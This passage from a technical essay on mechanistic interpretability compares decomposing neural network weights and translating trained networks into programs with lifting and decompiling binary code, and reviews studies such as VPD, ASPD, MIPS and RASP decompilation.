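K, the matrix that kept both features in place, is the identity matrix. It has only four entries, and there are still endless ways to divide it:

K = e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ

K = aaᵀ + bbᵀ, with a = (0.71, 0.71) and b = (0.71, −0.71)

K = ⅔(d₁d₁ᵀ + d₂d₂ᵀ + d₃d₃ᵀ), with d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

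All three are exact, except that the directions are rounded. By contrast, the bytes 48 01 d8 can be decoded in only one way once the analyst knows the processor's mode and the starting address.

The inputs can narrow the choice. If the network only receives (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first division needs one part for each input, the second needs both of its parts, and the third needs two or three. A method that penalizes using many parts per input would select the first division.

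To apply this preference, Bushnaq and colleagues define the causal importance of a part. It is a number g between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. At 0, one can remove the part completely without changing the network's output, and at 1 the part has to stay whole. They multiply each part by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. The output should stay about the same for every choice of r for every part. A part with g = 0 can therefore be absent, half present or fully present, in any combination with other unneeded parts. Checking all the combinations is impossible, so training draws the r's at random, which is why the method is called stochastic. A tiny network attached to each part predicts g, and a penalty keeps the predictions low.

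It would be much simpler to remove all the unneeded parts at once and check the output. The identity matrix shows why that isn't enough. Suppose the activations always point along d₁, d₂ or d₃. Take the three parts d₁d₁ᵀ, d₂d₂ᵀ and d₃d₃ᵀ at full size, and mark only the matching one as needed. The three add up to 1.5K, so include a filler of −0.5K that is never marked as needed. The total is K, as required, and each input needs only one part, where an honest division would often need two. For the input d₁:

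| Present | Output |
|---|---|
| part 1 only | (1, 0) |
| all three parts and the filler | (1, 0) |
| parts 1 and 2 | (1.25, −0.43) |
| part 1 and the filler | (0.5, 0) |

This fake division gives the right output when the unneeded parts are all absent or all present, but fails for the combinations in between. At the extreme, the same trick would create one part for every training example. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this would amount to a lookup table, which somebody could build without examining the network.

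The stochastic method avoided the trick in a test with a known answer. Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix into the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, and allowed the method 20 parts for each matrix. It used five for the matrix that compresses the features, one per feature, and two for the identity matrix. The rest shrank to almost nothing. When the network stored 40 features in ten dimensions, the method used 40 parts for the compressing matrix and ten for the identity matrix. A transcoder for the identity layer could have kept adding narrower latents, as SAEs do when they split features.

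The two parts of the identity matrix don't mean anything separately, though. Inputs from all five directions need nearly the whole matrix, so e₁ and e₂ would work as well as a and b. The meaningful unit is the sum of the two parts, and finding it requires grouping the parts that the network uses together.

The researcher's settings also affect the result. When Bushnaq and colleagues made the penalty on importance too strong in the network with 100 functions, the 50-dimensional operation split into roughly one part per function. When they made the penalty too weak, several parts responded to the same function. Other measurements revealed the problem in both cases, but a researcher would have to know to check them.

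### A language model in 9,972 parts

The 2026 study by Bushnaq and colleagues was the first to apply these ideas to a whole language model. The model is small, with four layers and 67 million parameters, and the researchers trained it themselves on part of the Pile, a large text collection. They divided all 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back.

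Random masks rarely include the most damaging combinations, so a new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for them. At each training step, it adjusts the masks of unneeded parts to change the output as much as possible, then adjusts the parts to reduce that change. It also penalizes parts that are needed too often. In some earlier runs, a single part served two unrelated computations, one when the activations pointed along its read direction and another when they pointed the opposite way.

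The researchers allowed 38,912 parts. By the end, 9,972 of them were alive, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. The model needed an average of 205 parts at each token position, about 2% of the live ones.

Many of these parts have recognisable jobs, including some in attention blocks, which are hard to describe with transcoders. An attention block contains several heads, each with its own query and key matrices for comparing tokens. A query part and a key part together add

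(v_Q·x)(u_Q·u_K)(v_K·x′)

to the score between tokens x and x′, leaving aside an adjustment for distance. In the model's second layer, one such pair directs attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. When the researchers removed the pair's contribution, all of those heads stopped attending strongly to the recent past. A researcher who studied one head at a time would have seen several partial versions of one operation.

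Units of operation should also be easier to edit than units of representation. Bushnaq and colleagues found a part that the model needed when an emoticon had just begun, for instance after a colon. They made the model continue with the letter "o" by changing the part's write direction. They compared this manual edit with small corrections to the same matrix, trained by ordinary fine-tuning. A correction trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit. One trained on ten examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit near the emoticons but more in the rest of the text. They describe the example as cherry-picked, so it mainly shows that such edits are possible.

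### More capacity and different seeds

VPD left extra capacity unused, whereas SAEs use it to split their latents. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many available parts, the number of live parts stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (This count is lower than 9,972 because here a part had to be active at least once per million tokens.) In transcoders, the number of live latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

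They also compared small and large decompositions by the similarity of their write directions. For per-layer transcoders, 57.0% of latents in a dictionary of about 4,000 had more than one match in a dictionary of about 32,000, which suggests that latents split as the dictionary grows. For VPD, only 2.7% of parts in the smallest run had more than one match in the largest.

The second number is only limited evidence against splitting, because a part with no good match at all would also have few double matches, and similarities between the VPD runs were generally low. Similarities were also low in the seed comparison, where the researchers matched each direction with its nearest neighbour in a run from another seed and averaged the cosine similarities.

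| Method | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD before training | 0.13 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the model's output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the model's output | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on its own layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on its own layer | 0.61 |

VPD scored well above chance and slightly higher than the transcoders with a similar objective, but well below transcoders trained in the usual way. Whole parts scored only 0.28 because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their read directions multiplied by the similarity of their write directions.

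The identity matrix suggests that two runs may disagree harmlessly, by finding the same operation and dividing it differently. If that fully explained the disagreement, grouping the parts should restore agreement, but the grouped components scored only 0.32. The researchers hadn't tuned the grouping carefully, so this score doesn't rule the explanation out. They also suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions and no single true one.

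The constraints on VPD therefore seem to determine how many units the model needs more reliably than which units those are.

### How much of the model the parts reproduce

The parts of a decomposition can sum to nearly the original weights and still leave out much of what the model learned. To measure this, Bushnaq and colleagues left out the remainder, the small difference between the parts' sum and the original weights, and calculated the resulting model's cross-entropy. They then reported the pretraining compute recovered, which is the share of the original training run that the model had needed to reach the same cross-entropy.

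| Parts present | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| the original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| unneeded parts reduced at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| only parts with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| every part multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

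The first two rows differ by only 0.01 in cross-entropy but by almost 18 points in compute, because a model improves very slowly near the end of its training. The last four rows matter most for explanation. A researcher who studies only the 205 or so parts needed at each position is studying something that predicts text about as well as the model did after a tenth of its training.

Gao and colleagues' SAE on one layer of GPT-4 scored about the same as VPD, which had the harder task of replacing nearly every matrix in its model. But GPT-4 is much larger and was trained differently, so we can't conclude much from the comparison.

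The requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination also holds only approximately. The researchers searched with increasing effort for combinations whose removal was damaging. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is zero when the two are identical.

| Search steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
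| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For scale, a model that ignored its input and gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the search had found ways to make the model perform much worse than that by altering only parts the model supposedly didn't need.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect a good decomposition to survive an unlimited search over combinations of parts to remove. Parts in superposition overlap slightly, and such a search can add up thousands of tiny overlaps that would never coincide in practice. They suggest testing the decomposition against the removals a researcher would actually make. This is sensible, but it weakens the guarantee that explanations of single inputs will fit together into an explanation of the whole model. Allowing every combination was meant to provide that guarantee, and nobody knows how much robustness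 it requires.

VPD also takes a lot of compute. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the compute needed by recovering only the parts of the network that process chosen inputs. One large component handles everything else. They used this method to extract a sub-model for CSS, the language that describes the appearance of web pages.

### Tying parts to features

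The most recent method uses representations to choose the operations. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) addresses the problem, illustrated by the identity matrix, that one matrix has many possible decompositions. Its solution, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), learns a dictionary of features and a set of weight parts together and pairs each feature with one part.

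An encoder like an SAE's looks at the residual stream and selects the active features. The selection does two jobs. A decoder uses the active features to rebuild the residual stream, which keeps them meaningful as features. The same selection also switches on the matching parts, which have to reproduce the output of the weight matrix:

ŷ = Σ g_c (v_c·x) u_c,

where g_c is 1 if feature c is active and 0 otherwise. The training signal comes directly from the matrix's own output, whereas VPD's has to pass back from the end of the model through all the later layers.

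Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix in each of three models. For Qwen-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, they used the attention output matrix of layer 17. They gave a language model four passages on which one part was active and one passage on which a different part was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-3-8B |
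|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

VPD's parts were close to meaningless on the two larger models. Ignoring parts with an importance of 0.1 or less raised its score on GPT-2 to 0.53, but barely helped on the other models. A plain transcoder did as well as ASPD on Qwen, so ASPD's advantage there depends on other tests.

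In one of these, the researchers chose a feature from a separately trained SAE, deleted the weight parts that seemed to affect it most and measured how much of the resulting change fell on that feature. On Qwen, ASPD's share was 6.7 times as large as for randomly chosen parts, compared with 2.5 times for the transcoder and 0.9 for VPD. ASPD's share was still only 5.3%, so nearly all of the change fell on other features.

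They also divided all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts, and used these to study how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One part responds to repeated names, and a pair of parts several layers later helps an attention head find the name the model should avoid. Deleting this pair from the weights largely suppressed that head's attention to the repeated name. The researchers knew what to look for because earlier work had identified the attention heads responsible, so this is a successful check against a known answer rather than a discovery.

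ASPD achieves this by dropping two of VPD's constraints. Its parts don't have to add up to the original matrix, and the unneeded parts don't have to be removable in every combination. When Cao and colleagues added these constraints to their transcoder, most of its scores fell. But those constraints exposed the fake division of the identity matrix. ASPD could accept that division without penalty, because part 1 alone gives the right output for d₁ and the method never tests other combinations. Cao and colleagues describe a transcoder as a special case of their approach. Like a transcoder, ASPD may compute the right answer in a different way from the original network, though fitting matrix by matrix leaves less room for this.

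The best current evidence for operations as units comes from two methods, VPD and ASPD. VPD stays close to the network's own weights but has worked well only on small models. ASPD produces readable parts in a larger model, but the evidence that those parts belong to the network itself is weaker.

### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

Researchers who have a set of parts or latents usually connect them in an attribution graph. Its nodes are the units that were active on one prompt, and its edges estimate how much each unit influenced later ones. Such graphs are good at showing where information came from, but they don't contain the rules for how it was combined.

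Suppose two units with strengths a and b feed a third. A common measure of each unit's influence is its strength times the slope of the output with respect to that strength. On a prompt where a = b = 1, three quite different rules produce the same graph.

| Rule for the third unit | Output at a = b = 1 | Influence of a | Influence of b | Output at a = b = 0 | Output at a = b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
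| ReLU(a + b − 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| a × b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| a + b − 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |

Someone with only the graph could not predict the third unit's strength on another prompt. A computational graph would give the rule at each node, so anyone could run it on new inputs. A disassembled program already gives such rules, since `add rax, rbx` defines a result for every pair of values the registers could hold.

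Influence estimates based on slopes can also be badly wrong. Suppose an attention head gives two tokens scores of 10 and 0, so softmax gives the first a weight of 0.99995. The slope there is nearly zero, so the estimated drop in that weight from reducing the 10 to 0 is about 0.0005. The weight would actually drop to 0.5.

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their own graphs have these limits, and that nobody could compute the model's output from a graph without the model. Their parts do better than the graphs in one respect, because the network still runs when the parts replace its weight matrices. But with all the parts present, the result is just the original network in other coordinates. To run the network with only the needed parts, they use a separate transformer to predict which parts those are. It makes this prediction from the original model's activations at every layer, including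 those at later tokens, so the original model has to run first.

The missing rules are mostly at the neurons, where the effect of each part could in the worst case depend on all the others. In a preliminary study of their small model, Bushnaq and colleagues found signs that these interactions are simpler than the worst case. One possible reason is that a part that interacted with many others would be hard to remove without changing the output.

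## Can a trained network be translated into an explicit program?

Anyone can translate a trained network into an explicit program by writing out its arithmetic, but the result is as hard to understand as the network. Researchers want a much shorter program with the same behaviour. They have found such programs for small networks trained on simple tasks, and approximate ones for attention heads in language models, but not for a whole language model.

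Binary analysts have an easier job at this stage because they can translate a program one instruction at a time. This translation, called lifting, expresses the effects of each machine instruction in a processor-independent intermediate language.

### Lifting one instruction

Intermediate languages are very small. *Get rid of inline assembly through verification-oriented lifting* (2019) describes one called DBA, which has two kinds of data (bit strings and memory) and three kinds of statement (assignments, jumps and conditional jumps). That is enough to express what x86 and ARM instructions do. According to *Interface Compliance of Inline Assembly* (2021), other tools' languages are similar and their statements have no side effects, so an assignment changes only what is on its left.

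Machine instructions can have side effects. For example, `add rax, rbx` stores a sum and also sets six flags, which are one-bit registers that later instructions can read. A lifter replaces the instruction with a fixed template that makes all these effects explicit. The last column shows the results when rax holds 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, and rbx holds 1.

| Statement | Meaning | Result |
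|---|---|---|
| t := rax + rbx | the lowest 64 bits of the sum | 0 |
| CF := 1 if t < rax, else 0 | carry: the sum is too big for 64 bits | 1 |
| ZF := 1 if t = 0, else 0 | the result is zero | 1 |
| SF := top bit of t | the result is negative, if read as a signed number | 0 |
| OF := top bit of (rax ⊕ t) AND (rbx ⊕ t) | overflow: the signed sum is out of range | 0 |
| AF := bit 4 of rax ⊕ rbx ⊕ t | carry out of the lowest four bits | 1 |
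| PF := 1 if the lowest 8 bits of t have an even number of 1s, else 0 | parity | 1 |
| rax := t | store the sum | 0 |
| go to the next instruction | three bytes further on | |

The carry and overflow flags differ because the bits of 2⁶⁴ − 1 also represent −1. The unsigned sum doesn't fit into 64 bits, but the signed sum, −1 + 1 = 0, is correct. The template changes rax only after setting the flags, since three of them depend on its old value.

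To lift `add rcx, rdx`, the lifter uses the same template with different register names. It needs one template for each kind of instruction. The formulas that libLISA recovers from a processor could serve as templates. A mistake in a template can be hard to notice. If the template for `add` set the carry flag incorrectly, the sum would still be right, but a later jump that tests the flag could take the wrong branch.

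### Errors in lifters

In *Scalable Validation of Binary Lifters*, Dasgupta, Dinesh and colleagues (2020) looked for such mistakes in McSema, a mature open-source lifter that translates x86-64 code into the intermediate language of the LLVM compilers. They compared its templates with a formal description of the instruction set by Dasgupta, Park and colleagues (2019). For each instruction, they used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, to find any starting state in which the template and the description gave different results. Unlike random testing, this covers every state, including the rare cases that libLISA missed.

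They checked 1,349 instruction variants this way and found 29 new bugs, all of which McSema's developers acknowledged. They also tested whole functions by assembling a second translation from templates that had passed, then checking whether both translations had the same structure after optimisation. This proved McSema's translation correct for 2,254 of 2,348 functions. The other 94 translations may also be correct, because two programs with different structures can do the same thing.

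More recent studies have found errors elsewhere. *Accurate and Extensible Symbolic Execution of Binary Code based on Formal ISA Semantics* (2024) reports five bugs in angr's RISC-V lifter and proposes working directly from a formal specification instead. *IsaBIL* (2025), a formal model of the intermediate language in the analysis platform BAP, exposed mistakes in the language's specification. These are ordinary programming errors, and developers can fix them one template at a time.

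An optimised binary doesn't determine a unique source program, so even a perfect lifter doesn't recover the original. *ATLAS* (2026), a recent lifting system, is therefore designed to produce code that behaves like the binary and is useful for analysis. Still, every instruction has a translation, which the lifter can apply without a search.

### A literal translation of a network

Templates work for networks as well. The neuron described earlier, with weights 3 and −4 and no bias, becomes

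t := 3x₁ − 4x₂

h := t if t > 0, otherwise 0.

With a few more templates for attention and normalisation, a short script could translate all of Llama 3.1 8B into an explicit program. At one multiplication per line, the program would have billions of lines. Apart from rounding differences, it would predict the same tokens as the model, but it would explain how the model works no better than the file of weights does.

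Lifted machine code is more useful than a literal translation of a network into a program, although it is just as literal. A register usually holds one meaningful quantity at a time, and branches let an analyst ignore code that doesn't run on a given input. In the network's program, nearly every line runs on every input, and many variables are coordinates that mix several features.

The useful program would be far shorter. No set of templates can produce it, so researchers have to search for it and may not find it.

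### Automata from recurrent networks

Early attempts at translation concentrated on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and store their memory in a vector called the hidden state. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav turned networks that accept or reject strings into finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and symbol. For example, an automaton that accepts only strings of 0s and 1s that never contain 000 needs four states. Three record whether the string so far ends in no zeros, one or two, and the fourth is for strings that already contain 000.

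One method for extracting an automaton from a recurrent network uses L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton from two kinds of query. The first is whether the network accepts a particular string, which the method answers by running the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every string, which nobody can check directly. The method approximates an answer by dividing the space of hidden states into regions and treating each region as a state of a second automaton. If the two automata classify a string differently, the method runs the network on that string to find out which one is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the method gives L* the string as a counterexample, and if the second automaton is wrong, it splits one of the regions.

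This worked well on small languages. Weiss and colleagues recovered seven standard test languages in under two seconds each. They also trained networks on 54 randomly generated languages and recovered 36 of them exactly, with a limit of 30 seconds per network.

### From hidden states to Python

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that turns recurrent networks into Python code. The researchers trained networks on 62 tasks involving lists of bits or integers, leaving out any task that no network learned perfectly. MIPS extracted a correct program for 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 of the tasks from examples alone, but missed 13 that MIPS solved.

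MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task. It then simplifies the weights by changing the coordinates of the hidden state, which are as arbitrary as those of a residual stream, to make as many weights as possible zero or whole numbers. Without this step, the program for adding up the last five numbers had variables that started at values such as 198 and 483, and updates such as b − c − d − e + x + 480. With it, the program stored the last five numbers and added them.

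Next, MIPS looks for discrete values in the hidden states. In the network for binary addition, the states formed four tight clusters, which is the right number for two bits. MIPS tried all 24 ways to label the clusters and kept the one that gave the shortest program. Reading digits s and t from right to left, the program computes

digit = carry ⊕ s ⊕ t

new carry = 1 if carry + s + t > 1, otherwise 0.

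The program uses the addition method that children learn at school, but in binary. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that it adds any two binary numbers correctly. No amount of testing could have proved this about the network.

MIPS looks for integers by checking whether the hidden values lie on an evenly spaced grid. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 equal 1.5k + 0.2 for k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. A search program then looks for a formula that connects the integers, and each candidate is either exactly right or wrong, as with machine instructions.

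Most failures occurred because the states weren't discrete enough. Noise sometimes gave a few states the wrong integer, so no simple formula fitted all of them. Other networks used continuous quantities, such as when finding the most frequent number in a list. Trying every labelling also quickly becomes impossible as bits are added, since three bits allow 40,320 labellings and four allow about 21 trillion.

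### Transformers with named variables

MIPS requires a network that has learned discrete states without being constrained to. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) instead built discrete states into a transformer. The transformer's residual stream is a list of separate named variables, so features can't overlap. Each attention head reads particular variables and uses a yes-or-no rule to determine which positions match. Each MLP is small enough to write out as a lookup table. Training starts with a mixture of the options for each choice and gradually narrows it to one.

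After training, a fixed procedure converts the network into Python code modelled on RASP, a small programming language from 2021 whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. On five of seven tasks, such as reversing and sorting short strings, the programs got more than 99% of the output symbols right. They were also competitive with a standard transformer at finding names of people and places in news articles.

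Each line of the code was readable, but the programs were not always easy to understand. One sorting program had about 300 lines, and one of its attention heads attended to a 1 near the start of the output and to a 4 later. A person can write a sorting program for a transformer with two layers and one head, but the best learned program used three layers of eight heads. Inputs were at most 8 symbols long for most tasks and 16 for the others. On longer inputs and larger vocabularies, accuracy fell much faster than for ordinary transformers, and in the worst case it was more than 50 points lower. Friedman and colleagues attribute this mostly to the training, because they could write correct programs by hand that training did not produce.

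The original results look weaker in a recent re-test. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) counted an answer as correct only if every symbol in it was right.

| Task | Correct symbols | Completely correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Double histogram | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Addition with hints | 91.5% | 39.7% |
| Ranking by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
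| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% |

Better training examples raised the score for addition to 76.3%. Some of the lost accuracy comes from the final conversion to a program. At one point in training, the addition network with its mixtures still in place answered 90.5% of the problems correctly, while the program extracted from it answered 14.2% correctly.

The code made it possible to find out why some answers were wrong. One program, which counted how often each symbol occurred, passed every sampled test but answered 6 when the input was seven 4s. It counted the 4s correctly, but 7 wasn't on its list of possible answers because no training example had 7 as an answer. After Lee and colleagues added such examples and retrained, all five new networks were correct on every one of the 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols.

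The ranking program was harder to explain. Given 1 3 4 3 4 4 4, it should list the symbols by frequency as 4, 3, 1, but it returned 4, 4, 1. For second place, most of the program scored 3 slightly higher than 4, at 15.89 points to 15.80. Another line correctly counted four 4s, and the learned weights for that count subtracted 8.58 points from 3 and 1.45 from 4, which put 4 ahead. Every line was readable and the count was right, but there was no evident reason for the weights that combined the evidence. Lee and colleagues could explain this answer but not the whole ranking algorithm.

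*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi et al., 2026) restricted the transformer further. Each variable is a single number, each attention head copies one number from one position, and each part of an MLP normally combines two numbers. A search program can then find a formula for each part. The method did about as well as MIPS on the tasks both were tested on, and it also handled continuous quantities. The paper used a special architecture because superposition makes it hard to extract formulas from an ordinary transformer.

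### Decompiling ordinary transformers

Translating a trained network into a program doesn't always require a special architecture. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style transformers by standard methods and translated them into a version of RASP that includes softmax.

The first step is a literal translation of the network, which is provably exact as long as each normalisation step acts like a fixed linear map. The translation defines its variables by which tokens and positions each piece of information came from and which attention heads it passed through, rather than by the coordinates of the residual stream, so most variables have a known meaning from the start.

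A full translation produces an enormous program. A model with four layers of four heads begins with two variables, the token and the position. In each layer, every head adds an averaged version of each variable, and the MLP then adds a transformed version of each variable that results. The number of variables grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head also needs one line for every pair of variables it might compare, so the four heads in the last layer, which read 2,000 variables, need 4 × 2,000² = 16 million lines. The full translation of one such model, trained to find the most frequent character in a string, had 16,201,616 lines.

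The second step removes everything that makes little difference to the model's answers. To avoid writing out the whole program, Huang and colleagues prune it in stages, removing groups of lines before single ones. Where they can, they also replace learned matrices with simple rules such as "the two tokens are equal". This reduced the 16 million lines to three, which calculate each character's share of the string and choose the largest. The program for a one-layer model trained on the same task went from 56 lines to three equivalent ones.

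Another short program checks brackets nested up to four deep. At each point in the string, it lists the symbols that may come next. Attention can only take averages, so the program works with the share of each symbol so far, including a marker at the start. After "(()" the shares are 1/4 for the marker, 2/4 for opening brackets and 1/4 for closing ones. The marker occurs once, so here a share of 1/4 represents one symbol, and the difference of 1/4 between opening and closing brackets means one bracket is still open. Another opening bracket may follow if the difference is less than four times the marker's share. A closing bracket may follow if the difference is positive, and the string may end if it is zero.

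Huang and colleagues counted a decompilation as successful if the program matched the model's entire answer on at least 90% of inputs. They trained the models on inputs shorter than 50 symbols, and success depended heavily on whether the models also worked on inputs of up to 150 symbols.

| Type of task | Tasks where a model worked on longer inputs | Decompiled | Tasks where none did | Decompiled |
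|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

This pattern makes sense because a model that has learned a general rule should work at any length and have a short program. But the five failures in the second row show that a short program may exist even when the search fails to find one. In at least one of them, the method failed because the normalisation step was not close enough to linear. The test also included the longer inputs, on which a model without a general rule may behave erratically. When Huang and colleagues used only the training lengths, they could decompile some, but not all, of the remaining models.

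### Programs for parts of language models

The largest networks in this line of work are ordinary language models of up to three billion parameters, but the programs cover only part of them. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) generated programs for attention patterns, the weights that determine how much information each token receives from the others. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of each attention head's patterns on simple children's stories and asked it for a Python function that would reproduce those patterns from the text. They collected 1,664 functions, one for every head in four models, for about $150.

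The score divides the overlap of two patterns by their combined extent. If a head reads 70% from one token and 30% from another, and the program reads only from the first, the overlap is 0.7 and the combined extent is 1.3, for a score of 54%. The average score with the best program for each head was 69% for GPT-2 and 79% for the three-billion-parameter Llama. For GPT-2, a program written for another head fitted better than the head's own program in 95.8% of cases, which suggests that many heads follow a few common patterns.

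Hayes and colleagues also used the programs to replace heads' patterns in the models. Replacing the best-matched quarter of these patterns raised perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, by as little as 16% on average across three models, which corresponds to an increase in cross-entropy of about 0.15.

Many of the best-matched heads do very little, which makes this result less impressive. They read mainly from the first token, which often amounts to doing nothing. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads did no more harm than replacing their attention patterns with the programs' patterns. Replacement did less harm than deletion in GPT-2 and the larger Llama, and in TinyLlama beyond that quarter. The programs determine only where a head reads, so the model still relies on its own weights to determine what the head copies, and the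 MLP blocks have no programs.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, obtained a much stronger guarantee for a much smaller behaviour. He studied how a model the size of GPT-2 chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. He replaced one head's attention pattern with a program, and a solver confirmed that a path through one MLP block and that head chose correctly on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list.

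However, Somani used a modified GPT-2. He trained it with different attention and activation functions, removed the normalisation steps, installed the program and adjusted the weights around it. The architectural changes raised cross-entropy from 3.13 to 3.21. He had also tried to find an exact mechanism inside the trained model for choosing between square and curly closing brackets. This task has the same structure as the quotation-mark task, but the result was exact only when it included all 144 heads.

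Installing a program doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. In an early experiment on a tiny model, Somani inserted a program and then let all the weights adapt. The model recovered its accuracy by sending the information along another route, which made the program irrelevant. In the larger model, he therefore froze all the weights outside the program's own head.

### Networks with no short program

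A short program that describes a task may not describe a network trained to perform it. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses, which a one-line rule can define. The network made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Yet when they tried to extract an automaton from it, they soon found that the network also accepted "25.net", which breaks the rule because it has no @ sign. Each correction made the automaton larger, and the last automaton extracted before time ran out had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings.

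Whether a short program exists also depends on the programming language. A language with a counter needs only a few lines to recognise balanced brackets of every depth, but no finite automaton can do it, because it would have to keep track of an unlimited number of open brackets. When Weiss and colleagues tried to extract an automaton for this rule from a trained network, each new counterexample produced an automaton that handled one more level of nesting, up to eight.

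A language model is hard to translate mostly because it has learned so much. Huang and colleagues think a simple RASP program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, given the grammar and world knowledge in its training data. Any program that answers the same factual questions must store the same facts, so it can't be short in any programming language. It could still be readable, like an encyclopedia, if the facts were separate entries. Huang and colleagues are more hopeful about finding short programs for single algorithmic tasks inside language models. Researchers have found one likely example in real models, a pair of attention heads that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

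This evidence only partly supports the missing-basis thesis. MIPS could write its program for addition as soon as it had found the two bits, so finding the units was the main difficulty. But Huang and colleagues described all their transformers in terms of the same tokens and positions, and the search still found no short program for some of them. Those units were sometimes incomplete, because an MLP's output can't always be interpreted in those terms. Even so, whether the search found a short program seems to have depended at least as much on what the network had learned as on the units available to describe it.

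## Would a perfect set of features make a network as easy to understand as a binary?

A perfect set of features would probably not make a network as easy to understand as a binary, although it would remove some of the worst obstacles. It would show what the network represents on any input, but a researcher would still have to work out how the network combines the features, which combinations matter and what the network as a whole does. Binary analysts face the same work after disassembly, but they have an easier time because people designed the program in parts and for a purpose.

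### A perfect list

Suppose a researcher has a language model's weights and a complete list of its features at every layer, each with its direction and an accurate label. For any input, the researcher also knows which features are active and their exact strengths, so adding up the directions, scaled by their strengths, reproduces the activations with no error.

A perfect set of features would solve most of the problems with SAEs, because the features would not depend on the seed or the dictionary size and the reconstruction would leave nothing out. Even a small omission could matter. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a discussion among AI safety researchers, one participant estimated that an explanation capturing less than 98% of GPT-4's performance, relative to a crude baseline, would describe a model about as good as GPT-3.5.

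A perfect set of features wouldn't include the rules for combining them. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2a + b − 3c − 1), where a, b and c are features that are each 0 or 1. Feature b has no effect by itself. It raises the neuron's output from 1 to 2 when a is also present, but has no effect when c is present too. Researchers can look up the formula in the weights, and this one is easy to understand. But a real neuron can take thousands of features as input, and thousands of neurons can contribute to one feature in the next layer.

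The number of possible connections also grows much faster than the number of features.

| Features | Ordered pairs (one could affect another) | Time to read them at one a second | Ways for two features to act on a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 100 million | 3.2 years | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| 10 million | about 100 trillion | 3.2 million years | 5 × 10²⁰ |

Ten million is a realistic number, since Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 12 million live latents. A thousand readers, human or AI, working nonstop would finish the pairs for 10,000 features in 28 hours, but they would need about 3,200 years for 10 million features.

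Nearly all of these feature pairs presumably have no effect worth knowing about. If 100 features are active on an input, only the 9,900 ordered pairs among them can matter for that input. But different features are active on the next input, and the list of features doesn't show which pairs to examine.

A program with 10,000 variables has just as many possible pairs, but its code specifies the ones that occur. The instruction `add rax, rbx` names both registers it uses, so a program of a million instructions has at most a few million direct links. Pointers are the main exception, because an instruction that uses one gets its data's address from a register, and the analyst may not know that address until the program runs.

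### Olah's case for variables

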